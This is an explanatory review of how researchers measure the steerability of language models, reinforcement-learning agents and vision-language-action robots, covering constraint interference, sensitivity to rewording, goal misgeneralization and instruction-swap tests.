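Testers can use constrained decoding to enforce the required answer format instead of relying on the model to follow it. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program sets the probability to zero for any token that would break the format and scales up the others, so every completed answer has the right format.

Enforcing the output format removes steerability from the capability measurement, because every model then complies equally. It can also enforce rules about how a model works. In a test of what models can do without writing out their reasoning, a model that reasons anyway would score too high, and a format with room only for the answer prevents that. But the score then no longer shows whether the model would have followed the instruction by itself.

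Enforcing a format by blocking tokens could also make the answers worse. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eleven open-weight models and found that most apparent losses came from comparing different prompts and formats, not from the blocking. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by comparing each model's scores with and without a required format. The researchers tried to recover correct answers even when the format was broken, so the difference in scores mostly reflects worse answers rather than unreadable ones.

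Averaged over three tests of reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 62.5% when it could answer freely. It lost 6.6 points when the prompt asked for a format and 8.7 when a program also enforced it. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost nothing. Enforcement failed badly with GPT-5.4 nano, which lost 59.4 points on mathematics when a program enforced XML, a format for structured data, but 2.7 when the prompt only asked for it. The open-weight models recovered most of their losses when they answered freely and then reformatted their answers in a second step, so that is probably the safer way to measure a model's competence.

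### Measuring the two separately

To separate the two abilities, an evaluation needs to score the request and the constraints separately, and also score the same request without constraints. Yoon and colleagues did this with IFBench, but their judges couldn't tell a careless answer from one that an awkward constraint had made worse.

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, took their constraints from the model's own successful answers. They kept only the tasks that a model had solved without constraints, then described five features of each answer, such as its length, its method and a keyword. They added these features to the prompt as requirements and ran the task again. Because the model had already met all of these requirements while solving the task, they couldn't have made it impossible.

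GPT-4.1 mini scored 90.9% on IFEval and solved 77.1% of the programming tasks without constraints. With constraints added, it solved only 50.8% of the tasks it had solved before, a result one could not have predicted from either of those scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 91.4% of the tasks it had solved before.

These figures overstate the interference somewhat, because a model that solves a task once may fail it the next time even without constraints. As a control, Qi and colleagues tested six smaller models on mathematics problems that they had made longer without adding constraints. Qwen3-32B solved 95.5% of its problems again in the control and 91.3% with constraints, so constraints account for only about half of its loss. Claude's 96.7% in mathematics could mean that constraints didn't interfere at all.

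Their score also counts only whether the model solved the task, not whether it met the constraints, so it needs to be reported with a verifier's score. Even then, the two averages may not show how often a single response does both, which is what users care about. If a model satisfies the constraints in half its responses and answers the request in half, it may do both in half of them or in none. Researchers therefore need to report this joint rate and compare it with how often the model answers the same requests without the constraints.

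## Rewording tests: does the same task, stated differently, get the same result?

Most benchmarks word each request only one way. Someone with the same need would probably word it differently, and the benchmark's score doesn't show whether the model would still do what they wanted. A rewording test changes only the prompt's wording and keeps the task and grading the same. Specification sensitivity is how much the model's performance changes as a result.

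A steerable model should give the same result when only the wording of a task changes, and a different result when the meaning changes. A rewording test checks only the first. Suppose researchers ask a model to label favourable film reviews "positive" and unfavourable ones "negative". They try three wordings, and the model labels every review correctly each time. They then ask it to swap the two labels, again in three wordings, but it keeps using them the original way, so it scores 0% under every wording. The model passes the rewording test perfectly because rewording never changed its results, even though it ignored its instructions throughout.

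Researchers can detect such a model by pairing each request with another that calls for a different output. If they give credit only when the model gets both right, this model would score zero.

### Three statistics

The table below gives invented results for one model on five tasks, each stated in three ways. A 1 is a pass and a 0 is a failure.

| Task | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Passed under every wording |
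|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Score | 80% | 80% | 60% | 40% |

Researchers usually report one or more of these figures:

- Spread is the best wording's score minus the worst wording's score: 80 − 60 = 20 points.
- The average over wordings is (80 + 80 + 60)/3 = 73.3%.
- The share of tasks passed under every wording is 2/5 = 40%.

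The average estimates how often the model would succeed with a randomly chosen wording. The share of tasks passed under every wording matters more to someone who needs a task to work however people phrase it. Spread can miss differences on individual tasks. Wordings A and B have the same score, so a test with only those two would show a spread of zero, even though their results differ on tasks 3 and 5.

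Adding more wordings can only widen the spread and lower the share of tasks passed under all of them. Both figures can therefore be compared between studies only if the studies used a similar number of wordings.

### Colons and single words

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts, such as capital letters, spaces, and whether a list used letters or Roman numerals. They tested 53 classification tasks, keeping the worked examples the same. With ten layouts per task, the median spread in accuracy between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points. In a task that involved sorting short passages by four types of stereotype, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised a model's accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. The largest spread for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. For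 GPT-3.5, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum 56, even though the researchers searched 320 layouts.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks, rewording the instructions for each task to make about 5,000 in all. Some of the tasks asked for a word without a certain letter. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in those instructions lowered the score of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average but raised that of Flan-T5-XL, a larger model in the same family, by 46, so neither word was better for both models.

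They recommended reporting the average score across wordings for developers of general-purpose models, and the maximum for anyone building a product around one fixed prompt. The maximum is close to a measure of capability because it uses the best prompt found, and the difference between the maximum and the average resembles a steerability gap. On a rhyming task, a 7-billion-parameter Falcon model scored 74% with its best instruction and 17% on average. Picking the best of a couple of hundred instructions, each tested on 100 examples, inflates the maximum somewhat, but far too little to explain that difference.

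Other results from the same study suggest that something besides the models was at fault. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 had to choose which of two words rhymed with a third. Changing a comma in the question to a colon raised its score from 8% to 85%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so most of the failures with the comma probably weren't wrong choices. The model may have written answers that the scoring program didn't recognise.

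### How much comes from rigid scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that scoring methods account for much of the sensitivity to rewording in earlier studies. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. The traditional method scores multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. They compared this method with an LLM judge that read the model's written answer and decided whether it matched the correct one.

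On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B scored between 25% and 90% under the traditional method, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of four open-weight models also became more stable, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, where the scoring program could recognise equivalent expressions, scores varied little between templates under both methods.

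Later results support part of this argument. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scored each multiple-choice option by its most probable paraphrase, which narrowed score gaps on ARC by 1.5 to 2.5 points. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on questions from the US law school admission test under three conditions: no special prompt, an expert persona, and a constrained format. Each model's scores varied by no more than two points across the three. But the best models in that study scored 97% to 99%, so there was little room for variation.

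A model's total score can also stay the same when its results on individual questions change, because gains on some questions can offset losses on others, as with wordings A and B. Hua and colleagues had people grade answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all correct or all incorrect, which they take as evidence that templates hardly matter. But the result changed at least once for the other 27%, and for 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A person who asks just one of these questions could get a correct answer with one template and an incorrect answer with another.

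The objection also applies better to capability than to steerability. A judge that accepts a correct answer in any form properly credits a model's knowledge. But a model that writes a paragraph when the prompt asks for a single letter hasn't followed the instruction. If it does this under only some wordings, its sensitivity to wording is real, and such a judge won't detect it. Xu and colleagues, who found that rubric scores depend on the choice of judge, recommend checking format requirements with programs. These requirements also test the objection better, because the program checks exactly what the prompt requested.

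### Rewording requests that a program can check

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built IFEval++ from the prompts in IFEval. Each original prompt has nine variants, divided into three groups. For example, one original prompt is for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleep. A rephrased variant makes the same request in other words. A reconfigured variant changes the required length to around 450 words. A distractor variant adds a compatible request, such as a blank line between paragraphs, but the grading program still checks only the original requirement.

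Their measure, reliable@k, counts a case only if the model passes all k prompts in it. GPT-5 was the best of the 46 models they tested:

| Prompts that GPT-5 had to pass | Cases passed (%) |
|---|---|
| The original | 95.9 |
| The original and three rephrasings | 90.4 |
| The original and three reconfigured variants | 88.7 |
| The original and three variants with distractors | 86.5 |
| All ten | 78.4 |

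Only the rephrasings keep the request the same, and they account for a drop of 5.5 points, compared with the drop from 95.9% to 78.4% that Dong and colleagues emphasise. The reconfigured variants test whether the output changes when the meaning does. GPT-5 did nearly as well on those, although some of the new requirements were harder than the originals. Weaker models were much more sensitive to rephrasing. Qwen3-0.6B passed 58.0% of the originals, but only 41.4% when it also had to pass the rephrasings. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) reports that a reasoning model's IFEval score also fell notably when GPT-4o paraphrased the instructions.

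In a preliminary experiment, Dong and colleagues varied the number of words requested from Qwen3-8B. Raising a limit from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make the model fail on many prompts. Any answer that meets the first limit also meets the second, so those failures can't be due to a harder requirement.

Model size doesn't fully determine reliability. Llama 3.3 passed all ten prompts in 71.0% of cases and Llama 3.1 in 57.1%, though both have 70 billion parameters. The models were also capable of passing many of the prompts they failed. When a program picked the best of three answers to each prompt, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 passed all ten prompts more often than Llama 3.3 did with one answer.

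Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, isolated wording more strictly. They gave 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, 100 short questions to answer in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Each model answered each question three times in every wording, and a program counted the words. These averages exclude two Gemini models whose recorded scores were close to the minimum:

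| Wording | Correct length (%) |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1 |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9 |

The six wordings averaged 42.5%, with a spread of 21.2 points. In a second experiment, "Use no word count except N" scored 18.7%. The plain wording scored 49.2%, almost the same as before, so differences between runs can't explain the results.

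The scoring method also can't overlook a correct answer because of unexpected phrasing, since any answer of the right length passes. It counts headings and introductory remarks as part of the answer, so stray text may cause some failures. But the answers often weren't close to the right length. The average error was 0.71 words with the plain wording and 2.96 words with the lowest-scoring wording in the table.

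Unclear wording probably doesn't explain the lower scores. Zhan and colleagues asked five people whether each instruction required exactly N words, and for every wording at least 90% of the answers were yes. All five agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" did, but models scored 12.2 points lower with it than with the plain wording.

There is no simple rule about which wordings work. Negatives alone don't explain the lower scores, since the wording in the first row of the table contains two and scored highest. A positive sentence that put the number at the end, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", scored 36.7% with nine of the models, compared with 54.9% for the plain wording. When the requirement was for valid JSON, a format for structured data, telling models what to avoid worked better than telling them what to do.

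Wording also changed how the models ranked. With "Use no word count except N", 24.1% of model pairs swapped places, excluding ties, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first to fifth. However, hardly anyone would write that sentence, so the worst score in such a test is a poor guide to ordinary use. GPT-5.5 also ran without reasoning, so it had no chance to count the words in a draft. The more practical concern is that benchmark scores may be too high for people who phrase things less directly, because benchmarks tend to use plain wording, which was one of the two best wordings here.

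Rewording an instruction can also change the size of its effect without changing the direction. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) tested four paraphrases of each of three instructions, including one to consider multiple approaches to a programming task. Every paraphrase made every model reason more. But a concise version of the multiple-approaches instruction raised the amount of reasoning to 3.0 times the usual level, while a verbose version raised it to 6.7 times.

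### Wording or chance?

A model can fail a reworded request simply because its outputs vary from one attempt to the next. It is also less likely to pass all four prompts than to pass one, even if the four are identical. To measure the effect of wording, researchers need to compare results across different wordings with results from repeated attempts at the same wording.

In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of rewording a question with the effect of repeating it, using four models and three benchmarks. Each model answered every question in seven wordings, five times per wording. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs, answers to different wordings differed in correctness significantly more often than repeated answers to the same wording. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen3-8B differed in correctness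 6.6% of the time with the same wording and 17.2% of the time with different wordings, so chance accounts for more than a third of the disagreement in that case.

Giving the models one attempt at each of five wordings, instead of five attempts at one wording, raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance that all five would succeed by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Best-of-N sampling with a single prompt can therefore underestimate a model's capability and overestimate how reliably people can use it.

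In a larger test of more than 20 models, Faghih and colleagues counted the questions that each model answered correctly under some wordings but not others. For the median model, this was 55% of the questions in TruthfulQA, 37% in MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge), and 20% to 24% in each of three other benchmarks, two on mathematics and one on using software tools.

Models with the same average score can differ greatly in how consistently they answer reworded questions. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had averages within 0.1 points of each other. With five wordings of each question, Llama 3 was 10.0 points more likely to get all five right, while Llama 3.1 was 9.3 points more likely to get at least one right. Llama 3.1 may have guessed more inconsistently, since each question has four options and five independent guesses would include the right one 76% of the time (1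 − 0.75⁵). These results therefore do not establish that Llama 3.1 has more capability or that Llama 3 is more steerable.

Changes to a model can also affect its average accuracy and its dependability by different amounts. Faghih and colleagues switched on reasoning in six sizes of Qwen3. On MMLU, average accuracy with the original wording fell by 3.0 points, but the share of questions answered correctly under every wording fell by 10.9 points. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, that share rose by more than accuracy did at all six sizes.

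Larger and better-trained models generally seem less sensitive to rewording. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that almost all instruction-tuned models were less sensitive than their base versions, and larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones. Low sensitivity is a good sign only if the model is using the instruction.

### Instructions that contradict habit

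Models don't always use the meaning of a prompt. According to *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), Webson and Pavlick showed that language models can learn a task effectively from misleading prompts. To test whether a model is following an instruction, researchers can ask for something it wouldn't do by default.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, reworded nine classification tasks by changing their labels. A verbalizer is the rule for which word stands for which answer. For film reviews, a natural rule uses "positive" for a favourable review, a neutral one uses an unrelated word such as "lake", and a reversed one uses "negative". The reviews and the judgement required stay the same, so if a model succeeds with natural labels and fails with reversed ones, it can do the task but hasn't followed the instruction.

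Larger models generally did better with natural and neutral labels. The strongest, including GPT-4, did almost equally well with both. With reversed labels, scores rose with size for Vicuna and OpenAI's models, fell for OPT-IML, and fell and then rose for Flan-T5. OPT-IML and Flan-T5 scored well below the 50% that guessing would give, which suggests that they often kept using the labels' usual meanings.

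The reversed rules included swapping 1 and 0, swapping "yes" and "no", and swapping the tasks' own label names. The last was hardest, and GPT-4 scored only about 50% on average, doing well on some tasks and failing almost completely on others. It lost just 5 points on one set of film reviews, but 99 points on SICK, which asks whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. With only two labels, a loss that large means GPT-4 could tell the two cases apart almost perfectly but gave nearly every answer as if the labels had not been swapped. Rewording the instruction might not have changed its score.

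Asking the models to reason step by step helped, especially on tasks like SICK. With reasoning, GPT-4 did better than guessing on the swapped label names, but still scored 24.3 points lower than with natural labels. Reasoning already helped these 2023 models, so current reasoning models may do much better.

The reconfigured prompts in IFEval++ provide more recent evidence that models respond to changes in meaning, but they weren't designed to make models go against their habits. Chang and colleagues came closer to testing this by requesting rewrites that went against the usual correlations in text, such as making a passage harder to read but less formal. The 2025 models they tested still missed those targets by more than they missed ordinary ones.

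## Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning: one agent, many specified goals

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns states into actions, so that the agent collects more reward. Researchers usually make later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1.

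An ordinary policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. If developers train a robot with such a policy to walk to the kitchen, they have to retrain it with a different reward to send it to the bedroom. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), also takes the goal g as an input, so the same robot can go to either room without retraining. Steerability is unusually easy to test here because the goal is explicit and a program can check whether the agent reached it.

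### Which goals count

A goal-conditioned agent has a separate success rate for every goal. To get a single score, researchers choose a distribution p(g), which is how often each goal comes up in the test, and take an average:

success = sum over all goals of p(g) × (chance that the agent reaches g)

Suppose an agent can be given any of 100 goals. It always reaches the 10 goals it practised, but reaches each of the other 90 only 5% of the time. If the test uses only practised goals, the agent scores 100%. If the test draws evenly from all 100, the agent scores (10 × 100% + 90 × 5%)/100 = 14.5%. If nine requests in ten are for a practised goal, the agent scores 90.5%.

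The agent is the same in all three cases. The 90.5% is an estimate of how often its users would be satisfied, and the 14.5% is an estimate of how reliably it can be directed across the whole range of goals. The rewriting probe by Chang and colleagues spread its target texts evenly, so it measured something closer to the second quantity.

The choice of tasks affects an average in the same way. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) compared training methods on five difficult simulated tasks. One older method succeeded 78%, 92%, 53%, 21% and 0% of the time, for an average of 49%. Its average would have been 85% on its two best tasks alone and 10.5% on its two worst.

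### One value function for every goal

Many reinforcement learning methods learn a value function, V(s), which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from state s onward. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, a state d steps away has value γᵈ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, that is 0.81 at two steps and about 0.35 at ten. Because values rise closer to the goal, an agent can reach it by always moving to the neighbouring state with the highest value, but these values only work for that one goal.

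Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, trained a single function, V(s, g), to cover many goals, including some that were not in its training data. Their main method works as follows:

1. Find the values for a set of practice goals and put them in a table, with a row for each state and a column for each goal.
2. Give every row and every column a short list of numbers, chosen so that multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results roughly reproduces the table.
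3. Train one neural network to produce a state's list from a description of the state, and another to produce a goal's list from a description of the goal.
4. For a new goal, use the second network to produce its list, then combine that with the list for the current state to estimate the value.

The method works because similar goals produce similar values. If two goals are in the same corner of a maze, almost every position has a similar value for both, so a network that has learned the values for one goal has learned most of what it needs for the other.

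How well the function handled new goals depended on how they differed from the ones it was trained on. In one small world, the researchers trained it on a random half of the possible goals, and it gave useful values for the other half. They then trained it on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze and tested it on goals in the fourth. It scored 24% (±8 points), where 0% is random movement and 100% is perfect behaviour. The agent could often head toward an unfamiliar room, but its control was far from reliable.

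### Learning from attempts that miss

An agent rewarded only for reaching its goal may never receive a reward. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a row of bits that the agent must match to a target row by flipping one bit at a time. With 50 bits, there are more than 10¹⁵ possible rows, so an untrained agent will practically never reach the target by luck, and all its attempts score equally badly.

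In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), they solved this by changing the goal after the attempt:

1. Choose a goal and a starting state, let the agent act, and record every state and action.
2. Store the record with the rewards for the original goal. If the attempt failed, every step counts as a failure.
3. Make a copy of the record, replace the goal with a state that the agent actually reached, and calculate the rewards again. The copy is now a record of success.
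4. Train the agent on both versions.

For example, an agent that starts at 0000 with the target 1111 may end at 0110. It has failed, but the attempt shows how to get from 0000 to 0110. Relabelling is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. It requires a learning method that can use actions the agent took while pursuing a different goal.

A standard algorithm solved the puzzle with up to 13 bits, and the same algorithm with relabelling solved it with up to 50. The researchers then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a specified position. The arm performed all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and learned none of them without it. The obvious alternative, rewarding the arm for getting closer to the target, failed on every task. In some of those experiments, the arm learned not to touch the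 box, presumably because a clumsy push could move it further from the target.

Even when only one goal mattered, the arm learned faster if the target varied between attempts than if it was always the same. In this case, training an agent to pursue whatever goal it receives also made it more capable.

One weakness is that the relabelled goals come from the states the agent happens to reach. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that the chance of reaching a distant goal by random exploration falls exponentially with distance, so the agent may have no successful attempts at it to learn from. The agent therefore practises mostly on nearby goals. The user studies of image generators had a similar bias toward typical outputs.

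### Where goal-reaching stands

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for agents that learn only from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour. The agents guide simulated bodies through mazes, stack cubes with a robot arm, or press buttons on a grid where each press also changes the neighbouring buttons. The stated aim is to reach any state from any other in as few steps as possible, but the score is only the average success rate on five set goals per task.

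The six methods that Park and colleagues tested mostly failed at the hardest tasks. The best one guided a humanoid through the largest maze 12% of the time, and none ever arranged four cubes correctly.

Jeon and Lee's method, DCRL, does much better. It repeatedly cuts each recorded route in half, learns values for the shortest pieces first, and multiplies them to get values for longer ones. If w is a point on the route from s to g, then V(s, g) = V(s, w) × V(w, g). With γ = 0.9, a two-step piece and a three-step piece give 0.81 × 0.729 ≈ 0.59, which is 0.9⁵, the correct value for five steps. When Jeon and Lee reversed the order and trained on the long routes first, success in the humanoid maze fell from 93% to 18%.

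The table compares the success rates, in percent, of DCRL and SHARSA, the earlier method with the best average on five of the benchmark's hardest tasks.

| Task | SHARSA | DCRL |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in the largest maze | 42 | 93 |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 5 | 90 | 100 |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 6 | 55 | 87 |
| Arranging four cubes | 74 | 37 |
| Arranging eight cubes | 15 | 5 |
| Average | 55 | 64 |

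Some of the progress since 2024 comes from the much larger collections of recorded behaviour used in these tests rather than from better methods. The HIQL method scored 12% in the humanoid maze in 2024 and 25% with the larger collection.

Handling objects is still hard. In CALVIN, another simulated test, DCRL completed four subtasks in a row only 8% of the time, compared with 3% for the best competing method. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 60% for a task with a drawer, a window and a cube, up from 51% for the best older method in its comparison.

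Some OGBench scores don't measure whether an agent can reach whichever goal it is given. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026), for example, follows a common practice of using versions of the tasks that fix one goal throughout training and testing. An agent can do well on these versions without being steerable.

The multi-goal scores also mix steerability with capability. A robot arm that can't stack eight cubes will score near zero even if it tries to build the requested arrangement. To tell the two apart, researchers have to look at what an agent does when it fails to reach the goal.

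### An agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

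The researchers call this goal misgeneralization. In unfamiliar conditions, the agent continues to act capably but appears to pursue a goal other than the one the reward was for, so it earns little reward. In training, moving right always led to the coin, so an agent that learned "move right" earned as much reward as one that learned "get the coin".

The agents pursued the wrong goal even though they had the skills to reach the coin. Reaching a coin halfway along a level takes the same running and jumping as reaching the end, and usually less of it. Langosco and colleagues separately counted cases in which the agent died or got stuck as failures of competence. More practice on the same levels would have made the agents better at reaching the end of a level, regardless of where the coin was.

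More varied training helped. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, and the agents then went for coins anywhere.

To find out what the agents had learned instead, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. An agent aiming for the wall should have stopped there. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

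Deciding whether an agent acts "capably" is partly a matter of judgement, so the researchers also proposed a formal test. It compares how probable the agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid world, the test gave a 0.9999 probability of pursuing a goal to an agent that went to the goal's old position, and 0.07 to one that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started somewhere new. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, and it requires assumptions about which goals are likely.

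A success rate alone can hide the problem. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the original experiment, the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. The trained agent went past coins that were not in its path, and its small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

Sometimes training doesn't fully determine the goal. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of the cases they counted. Its training hadn't established whether colour or shape mattered, so anyone who wanted it to look for lines would have needed to include lines of other colours in its training.

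None of these agents had a goal input, so nobody could have told them to get the coin. Adding a goal input doesn't automatically solve the problem, because if every training scene comes with only one goal, a policy that ignores g earns as much reward as one that uses it. Robots that take written instructions seem to have had a similar problem.

### Robots and written instructions

A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup", which serves as the goal g. Several models succeed more than 95% of the time on LIBERO, a common test made up of 40 simulated tabletop tasks in four groups. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that scores above 90% largely reflect memorised responses to particular scenes.

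*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, changing one aspect of the tasks at a time. Many did very badly when the camera moved. Physical Intelligence's π0, for example, fell from 94.2% to 15.8%. Rewording the instruction usually did less harm. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the strongest models, fell from 97.1% to 81.5%.

That could mean that the models understood the reworded instructions, or that they hardly used the instructions. A rewording test can't distinguish between these explanations, so Fei and colleagues ran two more experiments, keeping the scene the same in each.

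The first test left the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT still did about as well as before on the group of tasks about picking up different objects, and did much worse only on the group of long tasks.

Next they named a different object in the same scene and checked whether the robot picked it up. The success rate fell almost to zero. The robot took the alphabet soup, the target in the original task, when told to pick up the butter. In another scene, it took the butter when told to pick up the tomato sauce.

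The robot carried out the original task instead of picking up the butter, which is stronger evidence that it ignored the instruction than low success alone. Fei and colleagues also found that performance dropped sharply when they moved the target object, so a robot might fail to pick up the butter because it had never practised reaching to that spot. But that can't explain why it did the original task. It evidently could pick things up, including butter in other scenes, but acted on the wrong object.

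*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) extended the blank-instruction test by replacing every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". A version of π0 with an added steering method still succeeded on 96.2% of attempts in the object group, 79.0% in a group about spatial relations and 69.4% on the long tasks. It succeeded on only 5.4% in the remaining group, where all ten tasks share one scene, so the model can't tell from the picture which one to do.

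This is stronger evidence about LIBERO than about the model. A robot told only to "do something" is behaving sensibly if it does the usual task for the scene, and it might still do something else if asked. Testing whether a robot follows language requires changing the instruction, because removing it only shows whether the test requires language.

The same caution applies to newer scores on LIBERO-Plus. According to *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), π0.5, the successor to π0, scores 84.6% overall, well above the models in the original study. But the language part of the benchmark rewords instructions without changing their targets, so the higher score doesn't show that π0.5 follows instructions better.

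### Wrong task or failed task

When a robot fails after an instruction swap, it may have gone for the wrong object or dropped the right one. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) distinguishes these cases by recording both which object the robot makes a committed move toward and whether it completes the task. The policies in that study succeeded about 98% of the time with their original instructions, but the paper concludes that this success is not evidence that they follow instructions.

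*MESA* (2026) offers a simple measure. Let S be the share of attempts in which the robot completes the requested task, and D the share in which it completes a different task that was possible in the same scene. The language following rate is:

L = S / (S + D)

Suppose robots A and B both complete the requested task 30% of the time. Robot A completes a wrong task 5% of the time, so the requested task makes up 30/35, or 86%, of its completions. Robot B completes a wrong task 60% of the time, so its share is 30/90, or 33%. An ordinary benchmark would give them the same score, although robot A mostly needs more skill and robot B mostly needs better direction.

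The formula also splits the success rate into two factors, S = (S + D) × L. The share of attempts that complete any task, S + D, roughly measures competence, and L roughly measures steerability. Robot A's 30% success rate is 35% × 86%, and robot B's is 90% × 33%.

The split isn't perfect. An attempt in which the robot reaches for the wrong object and drops it doesn't count in L, so it helps to also record the robot's first committed move. L also depends on how many tasks the scene allows. With four tasks, a robot that completes one at random still gets an L of 25%.

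Tests on physical robots have been small. *RoboFollow* (2026) tried π0.5 on eight instructions from its training and eight it had not seen, with five attempts at each. It succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with the familiar instructions and 6 of 40 with the new ones. The new set had more picking-up instructions, which were easier than stacking instructions. With the same mix, the success rate on the familiar set would have been about 60% instead of 50%, so the real gap is probably wider than the measured one.

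In one of these attempts, the instruction named a red cube, but the robot tried to pick up a blue one. This was a steering error, but the success counts don't show how many of the other failures were too.

### Making robots easier to direct

A likely reason for these failures is that the training data repeats the same instructions. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit which found that fewer than 2% of the instructions in VLA training sets are linguistically unique. If a scene with soup in a certain place nearly always comes with the same instruction, a model can learn the correct movement from the picture alone, just as the CoinRun agents could learn to move right.

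More training data doesn't help much if it keeps pairing each scene with the same target. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional demonstrations that varied the camera, lighting, background, wording and other conditions. Its overall score on their benchmark rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. But none of the variations paired a familiar scene with a different target, so there is little reason to expect the model to do better when the target changes.

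Another approach is to strengthen the instruction's effect when the robot acts. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) introduces LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that gives alternative but achievable instructions in familiar LIBERO scenes. Its method makes one prediction from the image and the instruction and another from the image alone, then shifts the robot's action toward whatever the instruction changed. The best version, which uses a separate model for the image-only prediction, produced gains of 15.5% and 8.5% in the paper's two main comparisons. The first version works without retraining the robot's model, so some of the missing steerability could evidently be recovered without further training of that model.

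Others change how they train the model. *APT* (2026) first pretrains the part of the model that produces movements, so that it makes better use of the rest of the model's language ability. In real-robot tests with 30 demonstrations per task, it outperformed π0.5 in every setting, especially with unfamiliar instructions. Both models followed familiar instructions well, so VLAs don't always ignore language, although following an instruction seen in training is a much easier test than following a new one.

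*Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) studies robots in which a large model plans and a smaller one carries out its commands. A more capable planner would add little to such a robot until the smaller model was steerable enough to follow its commands. Standard training labels are too uniform to teach a wide range of commands, so the researchers built smaller models that accept many more kinds.

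Developers have also begun to present steerability as a feature. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) cites π0.7, a 2026 model whose title describes it as "a steerable generalist robotic foundation model". A high language following rate on new instructions would support that description, whereas a high success rate alone wouldn't.

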